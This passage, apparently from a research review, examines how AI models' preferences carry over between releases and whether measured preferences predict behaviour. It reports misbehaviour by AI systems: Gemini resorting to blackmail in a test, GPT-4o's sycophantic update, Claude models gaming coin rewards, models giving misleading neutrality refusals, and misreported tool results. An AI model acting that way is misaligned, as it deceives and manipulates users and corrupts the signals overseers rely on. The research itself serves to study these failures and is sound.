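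The researchers then further trained eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of Republican and Democratic answers removed the preference, however strong it had been. With DPO, an even mix left the preference almost unchanged, and removing a strong one took a clear majority of opposing answers. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning never removed the preference, whatever the mix.

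Earlier training can also leave traces that don't show in a model's current answers. Some models favoured Democratic answers after both of two training stages, while others favoured Republican answers after the first stage and Democratic answers after the second. When Liu and colleagues weakened the effect of the second stage, 1% of the first group's Democratic answers switched to Republican, compared with 59% of the second group's. Two releases with the same measured preference can therefore respond very differently to the next update.

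### How old models pass on their habits

Old habits can also persist because developers often use existing models to write example answers for new ones. Liu and colleagues had models with known political leanings answer 5,000 questions from a test of mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up the leaning in every combination, even though the questions didn't ask for opinions.

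Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports a similar result for two of Gemini's faults: doubting that the year is really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts and changed only which model had written the answers. Both faults largely persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with answers from other companies' models.

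About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect on the confusion about the year, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with other models' answers removed it. These results are preliminary, but they complicate the finding about supervised fine-tuning, because a habit that appears at that stage may come from an older model that acquired it through reinforcement learning.

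OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread across several releases. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which one reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate about 78 times that of other responses.

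The habit also grew in training samples that didn't use the Nerdy prompt. Kaplan's fine-tuned models showed a similar spread, from harmful medical advice to self-interested answers. OpenAI thinks the goblin mentions spread further when it reused models' answers as training examples, and it found many such mentions in GPT-5.5's data.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI had to add an instruction against the habit in Codex, its coding program. A correction can therefore come too late for the next release and take full effect only in the one after.

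### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in rewards can also alter a model abruptly. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

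The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

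For example, suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.2 points higher overall. At 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher. Training would then favor the flattering answer, even though neither reward's scores had changed.

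The update generally did well in OpenAI's tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, as did the new reward, so both had the same weakness. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

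OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a launch, even when quantitative results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates and their known limitations.

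The explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and doesn't report removing the changes one at a time to test it. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which fits the later account but isn't independent evidence for it.

### Do written rules predict the next release?

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how each company's models should behave. These documents affect a model only if the developer turns them into training examples, rewards or tests. OpenAI says it considers agreement with the Model Spec when choosing rewards, and its expert testers also keep the document in mind.

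The GPT-4o update shows that a release can depart from these rules. OpenAI's first post about the episode, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, links to a rule against sycophancy in the Model Spec of April 11, 2025. Two weeks later, OpenAI released an update that was noticeably more sycophantic. A forecast based on that Model Spec would have got the direction of the change wrong.

This is a weak test of whether revisions matter, because the rule may have been older than the April version, and much of the training may have taken place before that version. OpenAI's later models fit the rule better. Bosnjakovic found that they were less sycophantic than earlier ones, but the same trend appeared at three other developers, so OpenAI's document can't be the whole explanation. The company had also just been through a public failure, which gave it another reason to reduce sycophancy.

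A better test would use a rule that changed between two versions of a document. Researchers would test the releases before and after the revision on that rule and on rules that stayed the same. If compliance rose from 60% to 80% on the revised rule and from 70% to 78% on the others, the extra improvement would be 12 points. This wouldn't prove that the revision caused the improvement, because a developer might revise a rule to describe behaviour it had already decided to train. The revision would be just as useful to a forecaster in either case, provided it accurately described how the next release would behave.

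### Does rising capability change preferences?

Greater ability could change preferences directly. A model that can write a reliable cache has less reason to install one, and a model that handles hard tasks well may receive more reward for them during training. Anthropic and Wang et al. both found that more capable models preferred substantial work more strongly, but the models they compared also differed in training, so capability may not explain the difference.

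Comparing different sizes within one model family reduces this problem. When Christian and colleagues compared Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of many sizes, Llama's relative preference for "Freedom" over "Love" generally grew as either model got larger. So the differences between the two families didn't disappear with size. But the score they used for each word also depends on how confident the models are:

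$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

Here p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give the word. If p is 5% and q is 40%, the score is 0.47. If both probabilities double, the score doubles, although Llama is still eight times as likely as Gemma to give the word. Some of the growth with size could therefore come from larger models concentrating their answers on fewer words.

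### Separating the causes

It is hard for outsiders to identify why a model's preferences changed. For example, Claude used custom code more in Amplifying's June study than in its February study, and several different causes would produce the same rise. The newer models may simply be better programmers. Their training text may have included more criticism of unnecessary software, or their rewards may have favoured programs that run without outside services. Anthropic may have written new guidance about simplicity, or corrected a tendency to install too much. Changes to Claude Code could also have contributed.

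A developer could narrow down the cause of a change by combining the old and new base models with the old and new post-training. Outsiders see only two of the four combinations, old with old and new with new. Suppose the old release produces custom code 12% of the time and the new one 21%. If the old base model with the new post-training reached 20%, post-training would be the likely cause. If it reached only 13%, the new base model would matter more, either alone or in combination with the new post-training. Testing the new base model with the old post-training would help distinguish those two possibilities.

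| Comparison | What stays the same | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and finished model | pretraining | total effect of post-training |
| Checkpoints from one training run | base model and training plan | when a preference changes |
| One post-training recipe on two base models | post-training data and rewards | what comes from the base |
| Several sizes with one recipe | training data and rewards | effect of size |
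| Training with and without one reward | everything else | effect of that reward |
| One release in two versions of a coding program | the model | effect of the program |

These comparisons are difficult partly because a base model often continues a question instead of answering it. Researchers have to phrase the test as a sentence to complete, and part of the apparent change may come from the new format. The effect of a training stage can also depend on the stages before it. Liu and colleagues found that models exaggerated the imbalance in their data less when reinforcement learning followed DPO than when it came first.

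Outsiders can make most of these comparisons only with models whose developers publish the base version or the checkpoints. Parikh's three sets of checkpoints all come from one laboratory, so commercial models may acquire their preferences at other stages. The last comparison in the table is easier because it doesn't require access to the weights. Amplifying could run Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 in the same version of Claude Code. If the gap of about 8 points in custom code remained, the update to Claude Code couldn't explain it.

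## Do measured preferences predict what a model does in use?

A preference that lasts from one release to the next helps a forecaster only if it also affects what the model does for its users. The usual inference is that a model that ranks A above B when asked will also favour A in use. If so, a cheap questionnaire can replace many expensive tests. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) regard predicting behaviour from low-cost tests as critical for safe deployment.

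Suppose a model ranks honesty above kindness in a researcher's questionnaire, and a user then asks for its opinion of a weak short story. The model may praise the story anyway, for several possible reasons. Its questionnaire answer had no consequences, so it gave up nothing by choosing honesty. Unlike the researcher, the user didn't mention either value, so the model may not treat the request as a choice between them. Or the model may have recognised the questionnaire as a test and given the kind of answer its training rewarded. Finally, the company that runs the product may have told the model to be encouraging. In that case, the preference for honesty could be real but too weak to override the instruction.

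### Advice and refusals

The best evidence for the inference comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models from two unnamed providers. They asked each model which recipient it preferred in all 2,556 pairings of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the same models which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice closely followed their preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The prompts contained no instruction for the models to act on their own preferences.

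However, the two questions are so similar that a model could treat both as asking which cause is better. The advice matched the preferences at least as closely as two ways of measuring the preferences matched each other (0.91 to 0.92). In Jee and Shaw's film study, advice and preferences correlated only weakly. Slama and colleagues also made it easier for the models to answer by having the user acknowledge that the decision was subjective and having the models begin each reply with a statement of compliance.

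Without that opening statement, the models often refused to advise. The researchers repeated each request up to 100 times until they got an answer, then ranked the recipients by the number of attempts needed. All five models needed more attempts for recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When a model disliked both recipients, refusals rose by more than the sum of the effects of disliking each one.

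The models also gave different reasons for refusing. For the most preferred quarter of recipients, three of the models explained 96% to 99% of their refusals by calling the decision personal. For the least preferred quarter, they gave this reason only 51% to 61% of the time and more often said they had to stay neutral. Someone who got a single refusal on grounds of neutrality could not tell that the model's own ranking had made it more likely.

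### From values to risky behaviour

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, tried to predict more serious behaviour. Their method, LitmusValues, ranks 16 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, such as truthfulness, care and privacy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each and identified the values that supported each action. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt promising trials for dying patients. If a model chooses to report the truth, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The researchers calculated an Elo rating for each value from many such contests.

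They then calculated how often a value went together with a risky behaviour, such as deception or seeking power:

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{P(\text{risky behaviour} \mid \text{the chosen action supports the value})}{P(\text{risky behaviour} \mid \text{it does not})}$$

Power-seeking was 78% less common when the chosen action supported truthfulness (relative risk 0.22), but 2.89 times as common when it supported creativity. Actions that supported care were more likely to involve deception (relative risk 1.69) and privacy violations (1.98), perhaps because protecting people can involve white lies or interfering in their private decisions.

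These figures reflect how the dilemmas were labelled as much as how the models behave. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the actions with both values and risky behaviours, and an action that supports truthfulness will seldom also count as deception. A model's ratings predict something new only if they relate to its behaviour outside the dilemmas.

Chiu and colleagues compared how much weight 28 models gave to different values with the models' published scores on HarmBench, which tests whether a model helps with misuse such as cybercrime and biological weapons. A higher HarmBench score means safer behaviour. Scores tended to be higher for models that gave more weight to privacy (a correlation of 0.51), truthfulness (0.43) or respect (0.40), and lower for models that gave more weight to sustainability (−0.55), learning (−0.49) or care (−0.48).

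Testing 16 values at the 5% level should produce about one significant result by chance, so finding six is encouraging. But the tests aren't independent, because one value's rating can rise only if others fall, and many of the models are closely related. Even the largest correlation accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the models' ranks on HarmBench.

These comparisons are between models, which is a more important limitation for forecasting. A developer that invests heavily in safety training might produce models that both value privacy and refuse harmful requests, without one causing the other. If the developer's next release ranks care higher, it won't necessarily help more often with cybercrime. Slama and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their own correlations hold within each model, so differences in overall safety training can't explain them.

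### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Slama and colleagues also tested whether preferences affect the quality of a model's work. They gave five models yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark and told them that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named recipient. Two of the five models were more accurate when they liked the recipient more, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 between preference and accuracy. Two others showed no significant relation. The fifth was slightly more accurate for recipients it liked less, but this result passed the researchers' threshold only on the smaller of two sets of questions.

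The correlation of 0.64 describes the order of the recipients, not the size of the differences in accuracy between them. The larger set had 9,427 questions. If a model answered 90% of them correctly, chance would shift its average for one recipient by only about 0.3 percentage points. Differences far too small for users to notice can therefore produce a fairly consistent order, and the researchers call the differences in accuracy small. On longer, multi-step tasks, they found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

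*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Zhou and Ackerman, is the most thorough test of whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, first ranked outcomes such as saving people from different countries or enacting different policies. Scores fitted to their choices predicted 94% of unseen choices, so the rankings were very consistent. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the results without seeing the promise.

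Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether other changes to the prompt affected quality. The table shows their results converted to log-odds, a common scale on which zero means no effect.

| Comparison | Wins for the first version | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or disliked outcome | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% | 1.20 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 0.46 |
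| Harmful cause or no stated cause | 40.5% | −0.38 |

The first result could easily be chance, with an interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Even at the top of that interval, the effect would be only about an eighth as large, in log-odds, as the effect of a plea for effort. The models could clearly do better work when asked, and the judges could detect it. After a plea for effort, for example, the reports on technical failures were about 66 words longer and proposed more concrete actions.

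This is strong evidence that the rankings don't act as incentives, but the original inference doesn't require them to. Someone can prefer tea to coffee without typing faster when promised tea. The models may also not have treated the sponsor's promise as real. Harmful causes did lower the quality of their work, but Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. The drop may therefore reflect a learned rule about harm rather than a general tendency to work for preferred outcomes.

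The distinction between effort and advice matters for the preferences that worry people most. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians. The competition results suggest that a model won't write a worse grant abstract when the money would help a group it ranks low. But they don't show that its advice on where to send the money would also be unaffected, and the donation study gives some reason to doubt that it would be.

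*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach a more positive conclusion about effort. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings were repeatable, with an average retest correlation of 0.88. The ratings correlated at 0.33 with an AI judge's scores for the finished work and at 0.18 with its length.

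The ratings also predicted which of two tasks a model chose when it had to carry out the one it picked. The model with the weakest link between ratings and choices would pick a task rated 50 points above the alternative about 69% of the time. This is good evidence that a model's ratings and choices reflect a common disposition.

The link with performance is harder to interpret because the tasks differed in difficulty. One task was to count from 1 to 1 billion. A model will rate this low and fail to finish it, but it may fail for reasons other than lack of motivation. Nahum and colleagues avoided this problem by adding different messages to the same task. A promise of $1,000 raised the models' ratings of the task and made them more likely to choose it, but messages meant to motivate did not consistently improve their work. Messages meant to discourage did lower its quality, but one of them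 included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less. On this reading, the results agree with Zhou and Ackerman's.

### When words and choices diverge

Wang and colleagues report that Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose in particular situations. Wang and colleagues also report that Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found almost identical stated values across models, while the models' behaviour often diverged from those values. If all models give nearly the same answers, even a reliable questionnaire can't predict how their behaviour will differ.

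In LitmusValues, Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, then compared the resulting rankings with those from the dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy 14th out of 16 when asked directly but first in the dilemmas. Across all 16 values, the two rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With so few values, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 in either direction to distinguish it from chance, so the rankings appear unrelated rather than opposed.

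Unstable answers don't explain this, because when the researchers added definitions of the values to the direct questions, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.98 and 0.99. A questionnaire can therefore give highly repeatable results and still not predict choices in a more detailed situation.

Chiu and colleagues call the models' choices in the dilemmas revealed preferences, but the models never had to carry them out. The comparison is therefore between answers to two kinds of hypothetical question, one abstract and one detailed. Even the answers to the detailed questions depend on the situation. Across ten models, privacy ranked on average 5.9 places higher when an action affected humans than when it affected other AI systems.

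Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, infer preferences from decisions under uncertainty. They ask a model how likely the possible outcomes are and what it would decide, then calculate which costs would make its decisions sensible. For example, suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of being ill and recommends treatment. If p is the probability of illness, treatment makes sense when

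$$p \times \text{cost of a missed illness} > (1-p) \times \text{cost of needless treatment}$$

Treating at a 20% chance of illness therefore makes sense only if missing an illness is more than four times as bad as treating needlessly. If the model's output describes the two mistakes as equally bad, that description conflicts with its decision. Wang and colleagues report only moderate coherence in the models' decisions, so a model may not always have a single weighting of the two mistakes to describe.

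*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) is especially relevant to releases because it compares different versions of one model. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about people who use AI. In one set, users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. On a questionnaire, the copy trained on the set about exploitative users gave much less trusting answers about people than the other trained copies did.

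Each copy then played a game in which it could send some of $10 to another player. The amount sent was tripled, and the other player could return a share. The copy that had read about exploitative users sent strangers less than the copy that had read about helpful ones, as the questionnaire would suggest. But it sent more than the original model, even though it had scored lower on trust. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo, the copy that had read about exploitative users sent less than the original ($1.10 compared with $2.30), which was consistent with the questionnaire.

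The models' stated expectations were no more reliable for predicting what they would do. After seeing a record of ten fair exchanges by a user of AI assistants, both Qwen copies expected a return of about $15 on $10, but one sent about $8.60 and the other only $3.70.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses games. It predicts a model's choices from preferences estimated in direct questioning. It looks only at the final round, where there is no later move to plan for, so poor planning can't explain errors in the predictions. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

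### What models will pay for

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested whether three Claude models would act on their stated interests in a simulated building. They first asked each model many times what it would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness, while Sonnet 3.7 leaned towards AI and creativity. They then put 20 letters in each of four rooms. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had one each of coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a short tour, the model could move between the rooms and read whichever letters it chose.

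In some sessions, entering a room cost coins after the first four letters. The favourite room cost 20 coins and the criticism room 2. In others, entering earned coins, with 2 for the favourite room and 20 for criticism. The table shows the share of letters that came from the favourite room, averaged over ten sessions. An even split between the rooms would be 25%. (The last figure for Sonnet 3.7 is an estimate from the average number of letters it read in each room.)

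| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 20% |

When no coins were involved, stated interests predicted behaviour well for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 but not for Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 4 was the next model in the Sonnet line, so the link between stated interests and behaviour seems to have changed between releases. The comparison isn't exact, because Sonnet 3.7's sessions were half as long and it often stopped early after mistakenly concluding that it had read everything. Still, forecasters can't assume that stated preferences will predict the next release's behaviour just because they predicted the current one's.

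Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference when choices were free, but lost most of it once coins were involved. Tagliabue and Dung argue that even 25% suggests a strong preference when the room costs ten times as much as the cheapest alternative. That argument is weak because a model paid only on entry and could then read many letters. The coins also had no other use. Models sometimes misjudged how many they had left, and some collected rewards by entering and leaving a room without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 gathered an average of 1,150 coins this way. The experiment shows that a small change to the rules can hide a preference, but it can't measure how much a model would give up to satisfy that preference.

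The same researchers gave the models a wellbeing questionnaire scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 on the plain version and 204 when they also told it to put its answer in a code block. Repeated runs of the same version typically varied by only about 5 points. A score that changes this much with formatting is a poor basis for predicting what a model will do.

### Which measurements come closest to use

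Abstract questions about values have predicted behaviour least well. A model can answer them very consistently, yet its answers may reveal little about what it chooses in a concrete case. Detailed dilemmas predict behaviour somewhat better, at least for comparing many models. Wang and colleagues and Nahum and colleagues asked models to choose a task and then carry it out, which measures real behaviour, but in an unusual situation. The measurements closest to ordinary use come from giving the model an actual job, such as adding a cache, buying a lamp or reviewing a paper, and recording what it does. These require less extrapolation, but each predicts only a narrow range of behaviour.

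Even a realistic test can mislead if users give instructions that the test left out, and instructions vary in how well they override a preference. *Right vs. Right* (2024) had models choose between two values in a dilemma, then changed the prompt to favour the other value. When the prompt conveyed the new preference only through examples, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed its choice only 44% of the time. Stating the preference explicitly worked much better. In a more recent paper, quoted in lydianottingham's *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, listing the desired order of values in the system prompt improved agreement with that order by only 14%.

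None of these studies measures how strong a preference must be to affect a model's choices despite ordinary instructions. We can estimate this roughly by adding an instruction to the Bradley–Terry model in the same way as position bias, as a fixed shift in log-odds towards one option. The table shows how often an AI model that prefers option A would still pick it when an instruction favours option B.

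| Instruction favouring B | Weak preference for A (60%) | Clear preference (80%) | Strong preference (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Mild: an indifferent model picks B 80% of the time | 27% | 50% | 83% |
| Firm: an indifferent model picks B 99% of the time | 1.5% | 4% | 16% |

A preference has to be stronger than the instruction against it to determine the result more than half the time. If a request leaves the choice open, as "add caching" does, even a weak preference affects the result. This fits the finding that preferences influenced donation advice much more than performance on tasks with a fixed goal. The effects of real instructions and preferences may not simply add together, and a model may treat some instructions as absolute.

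A preference that instructions usually override can still matter to a company with many users. With a firm instruction, a clear preference would raise the share of A from 1% to 4%, or from 10,000 to about 40,000 in a million requests. A test of 100 requests would probably miss the difference. A weak preference would raise the share only to 1.5%, and a tester would need about 8,000 requests with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

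## How well can the behaviour of the next release be forecast?

Anyone can forecast a new model's behaviour from earlier releases. Developers, and outsiders with early access, can also query the new model before launch. Early access should help most when behaviour is about to change. But when OpenAI forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour this way, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change.

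### Forecasts from past releases

The simplest forecast, persistence, is that the next release will behave as the last one did. A trend forecast assumes that the change over several past releases will continue. A family average uses the mean result across the developer's earlier models, which smooths out noise but is slow to reflect real change.

The table makes a small comparison of the three with Amplifying's data on Claude Code. It uses the four earlier Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8) to forecast how often Fable 5 would write custom code instead of using an existing tool. The trend is a straight line fitted to the four models' values. Figures are percentages of picks, except the average errors, which are in percentage points.

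| Category | Persistence | Trend | Family average | Fable 5, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caching | 46 | 63 | 27 | 57 |
| Error monitoring | 35 | 45 | 26 | 42 |
| Forms | 59 | 64 | 30 | 48 |
| Authentication | 50 | 45 | 49 | 64 |
| Email | 32 | 25 | 24 | 34 |
| Feature flags | 75 | 81 | 71 | 71 |
| Average error | 8 | 10 | 15 | |

The persistence forecast, which assumes no change from the previous release, was the most accurate overall, even though Amplifying presents these six categories as examples of a rising trend. The trend forecast was most accurate for caching and error monitoring, where custom code had become more common with every model. For forms, custom code had jumped from 27% to 59%, and the trend forecast predicted a further rise, but Fable 5 partly reversed the jump.

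This was an easy case for persistence, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have training data up to the same month. Applied one release earlier, persistence would have missed Opus 4.8's share in forms by 32 points. Trends may be no more reliable in other model families. In the open-weight families Fan and colleagues followed, a newer model was almost as likely to score lower on a test as higher.

A forecaster can also combine persistence with the family average, giving the last release less weight if its measurement was noisy:

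$$\text{forecast} = r \times \text{last release} + (1-r) \times \text{family average}$$

Here r is the retest reliability of the measurement. If the last release wrote custom code for 75% of feature flags, the family average is 71% and r is 0.8, the forecast is about 74%. This adjustment corrects for a measurement that was too high or too low by chance, but it makes the forecast worse when the family's behaviour has really changed, as it had in caching.

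### Scoring a forecast

A forecast that a tool will keep its lead is more useful with a probability attached. The Brier score measures how good such probabilities were. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

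The leading choice stayed the same in 13 of 19 categories between Amplifying's February study and its test of Fable 5. Suppose a forecaster had predicted "no change" with 90% confidence in every category. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the 13 correct forecasts would each score 0.1², or 0.01, and the six wrong ones 0.9², or 0.81. The average is 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50% in every category. With 70% confidence, the average would be 0.22.

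If events happen with frequency q and a forecaster always gives the same probability p, the Brier score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the error due to misplaced confidence, and choosing p well can remove it. The second term is 0.22 when q is 13/19, so a forecaster who gives every category the same probability can't score noticeably better than 0.22. Doing better requires identifying which leaders are likely to fall.

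The size of the lead helps somewhat in forecasting whether a leader will hold its position. All six leaders with more than 65% of the picks in February did so, compared with seven of the other 13. A forecast of 95% for the first group and 55% for the second would have scored 0.17. However, this cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, and it is just high enough to exclude Zustand, which had 65% and lost its lead. A cut-off of 60% would have scored 0.18.

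Another rule needs no cut-off. It uses the leader's share of picks as its probability of keeping the lead, so a tool with 94% of the picks gets a 94% chance. This rule scores 0.15, but it was also devised after the results were known, and its advantage over a flat 70% forecast is only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be luck. A share of picks is also not really a probability of staying ahead. AWS S3 led file storage with only 33% of the picks and kept its lead, perhaps because several rivals split the rest.

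### Filling in results from a few measurements

A forecaster with access to the new model can test it on a few questions and infer how it would answer the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tried this with benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's ability. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, but two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models on the benchmarks they shared.

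Their method, BenchPress, converts percentage scores to log-odds, puts all benchmarks on a common scale and fits

$$z_{mb} \approx \mu + a_m + c_b + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

where z is the converted score of model m on benchmark b. The overall level is μ, a_m measures how well the model does in general, and c_b measures how easy the benchmark is. The last two terms describe two further traits of the model, each multiplied by how much the benchmark depends on it. Older models supply the values for each benchmark. A few scores from a new model are then enough to estimate its own values, and the formula gives the missing scores.

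In the most relevant test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models and predicted each one's missing scores from a random selection of its other scores and from models released before it. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last figure makes the predictions look more accurate than they are, because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 published scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 25 errors is the third smallest error among the 15 scores that were actually predicted. The result for five revealed scores has the same problem to a lesser degree.

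Preferences may be harder to infer from one another than benchmark scores are. A more capable model tends to do better on most benchmarks, but a model that prefers PostgreSQL for databases needn't prefer Stripe for payments. Some broad tendencies might still be predictable. In Amplifying's data, a high share of custom code in caching would have suggested a high share in error monitoring, but it would have poorly predicted the share in feature flags.

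### Why single answers are harder to predict

Suppose a forecaster knows that a new release will change about 10% of its answers to 1,000 questions. If the changes are independent, the total will probably be between about 80 and 120. But the forecaster can't tell from the 10% figure which answers will change, and someone who depends on a few particular answers needs to know that.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for signs that an update would turn a right answer into a wrong one. They used open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Their main analysis covers five updates, such as Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. The signs they tested were the new model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how differently the old and new models processed the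 same text.

No signal worked best on every type of task. Confidence was the strongest on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, measures that compared the two models added useful information more often, but how much depended on the update. Combining signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

The results also depend on whether the forecaster knows which questions the old model answered correctly. Sheng and Lu compared pairs of answers to one set of multiple-choice questions, each pair containing one answer that the update broke and one that it didn't. Among questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model was less confident about the broken answer in 82% to 85% of pairs. On the full set of questions, this fell to 59% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is probably because the new model is also unsure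 about many questions that the old model got wrong, and an update can't break those answers.

Sheng and Lu then simulated a safeguard that sends the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The other two did not, because the old model gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right.

These questions have correct answers, and the models answered each only once, without randomness. Forecasting preferences is easier in one respect, because repeating a choice shows how evenly a model is split between the options. But many of Sheng and Lu's signals require access to the models' internal calculations, which developers of commercial models rarely provide.

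### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's approach, deployment simulation, has an unreleased model answer real past conversations in order to estimate how it will behave after launch. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
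2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking.
4. Have an AI grader with fixed instructions count the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After launch, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information. They left out business accounts, programming with Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

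The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine included inventing facts, misreporting what a tool had returned, and asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Two simpler methods served as baselines for the simulation. One was persistence, which assumes that the next release will behave like the current one. The other used OpenAI's existing safety tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and cover only nine of the 20 categories.

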